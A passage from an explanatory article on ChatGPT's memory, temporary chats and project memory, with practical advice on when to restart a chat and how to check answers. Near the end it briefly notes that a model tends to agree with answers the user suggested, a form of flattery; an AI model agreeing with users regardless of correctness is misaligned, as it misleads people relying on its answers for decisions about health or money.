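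These anecdotes from one person show how an error or an invention can persist after a restart, but not how common the problem is. The journalist also describes old and new versions of the same rule being stored together, so the model has to choose between two values, the same problem that causes errors within a single chat.

Deleting such a memory can take more than one step. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact but doesn't delete its source, and deleting all remembered information leaves past chats in place. ChatGPT may list the memories and chats that contributed to a reply, but the list can be incomplete.

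It is easier to keep information separate from the start. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), users can restrict a project to its own memory, so that nothing passes between it and their other chats. A temporary chat uses no memories or custom instructions unless the user asks for them when starting it. It is the closest thing ChatGPT offers to a fresh context for someone who wants a second opinion unaffected by earlier conversations.

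### Advice for users

The best-supported advice is to put the whole request into one message, even as a clumsy list. If the details only become clear during the conversation, the user can follow Laban and Hayashi's advice and have the model consolidate them, then check the result and take it to a new chat.

Starting a new chat makes most sense when the subject changes, when the model keeps repeating a mistake, or when a correction doesn't last. It makes less sense in the middle of editing a text, because the model needs the current draft. A user who does switch then should copy only the latest draft into the new chat.

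When a chat has to continue, it helps to repeat the facts that matter for the next answer. For example, "Write the shopping list for ten people, no nuts" is safer than "Write the shopping list". Telling the model to forget an old value does little, so stating the new one in full works better. Stock levels, budgets and other running totals are better kept in a spreadsheet.

A model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, particularly when the user suggested it. To check an important answer, the user can ask the question again in a temporary chat without mentioning the earlier answer or their own opinion. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the user has to consult another source to find out which. Matching answers are only mildly reassuring, because the same model may make the same mistake twice. For decisions about health, money or a discovery that seems too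 good to be true, the second opinion should come from a person who knows the subject.
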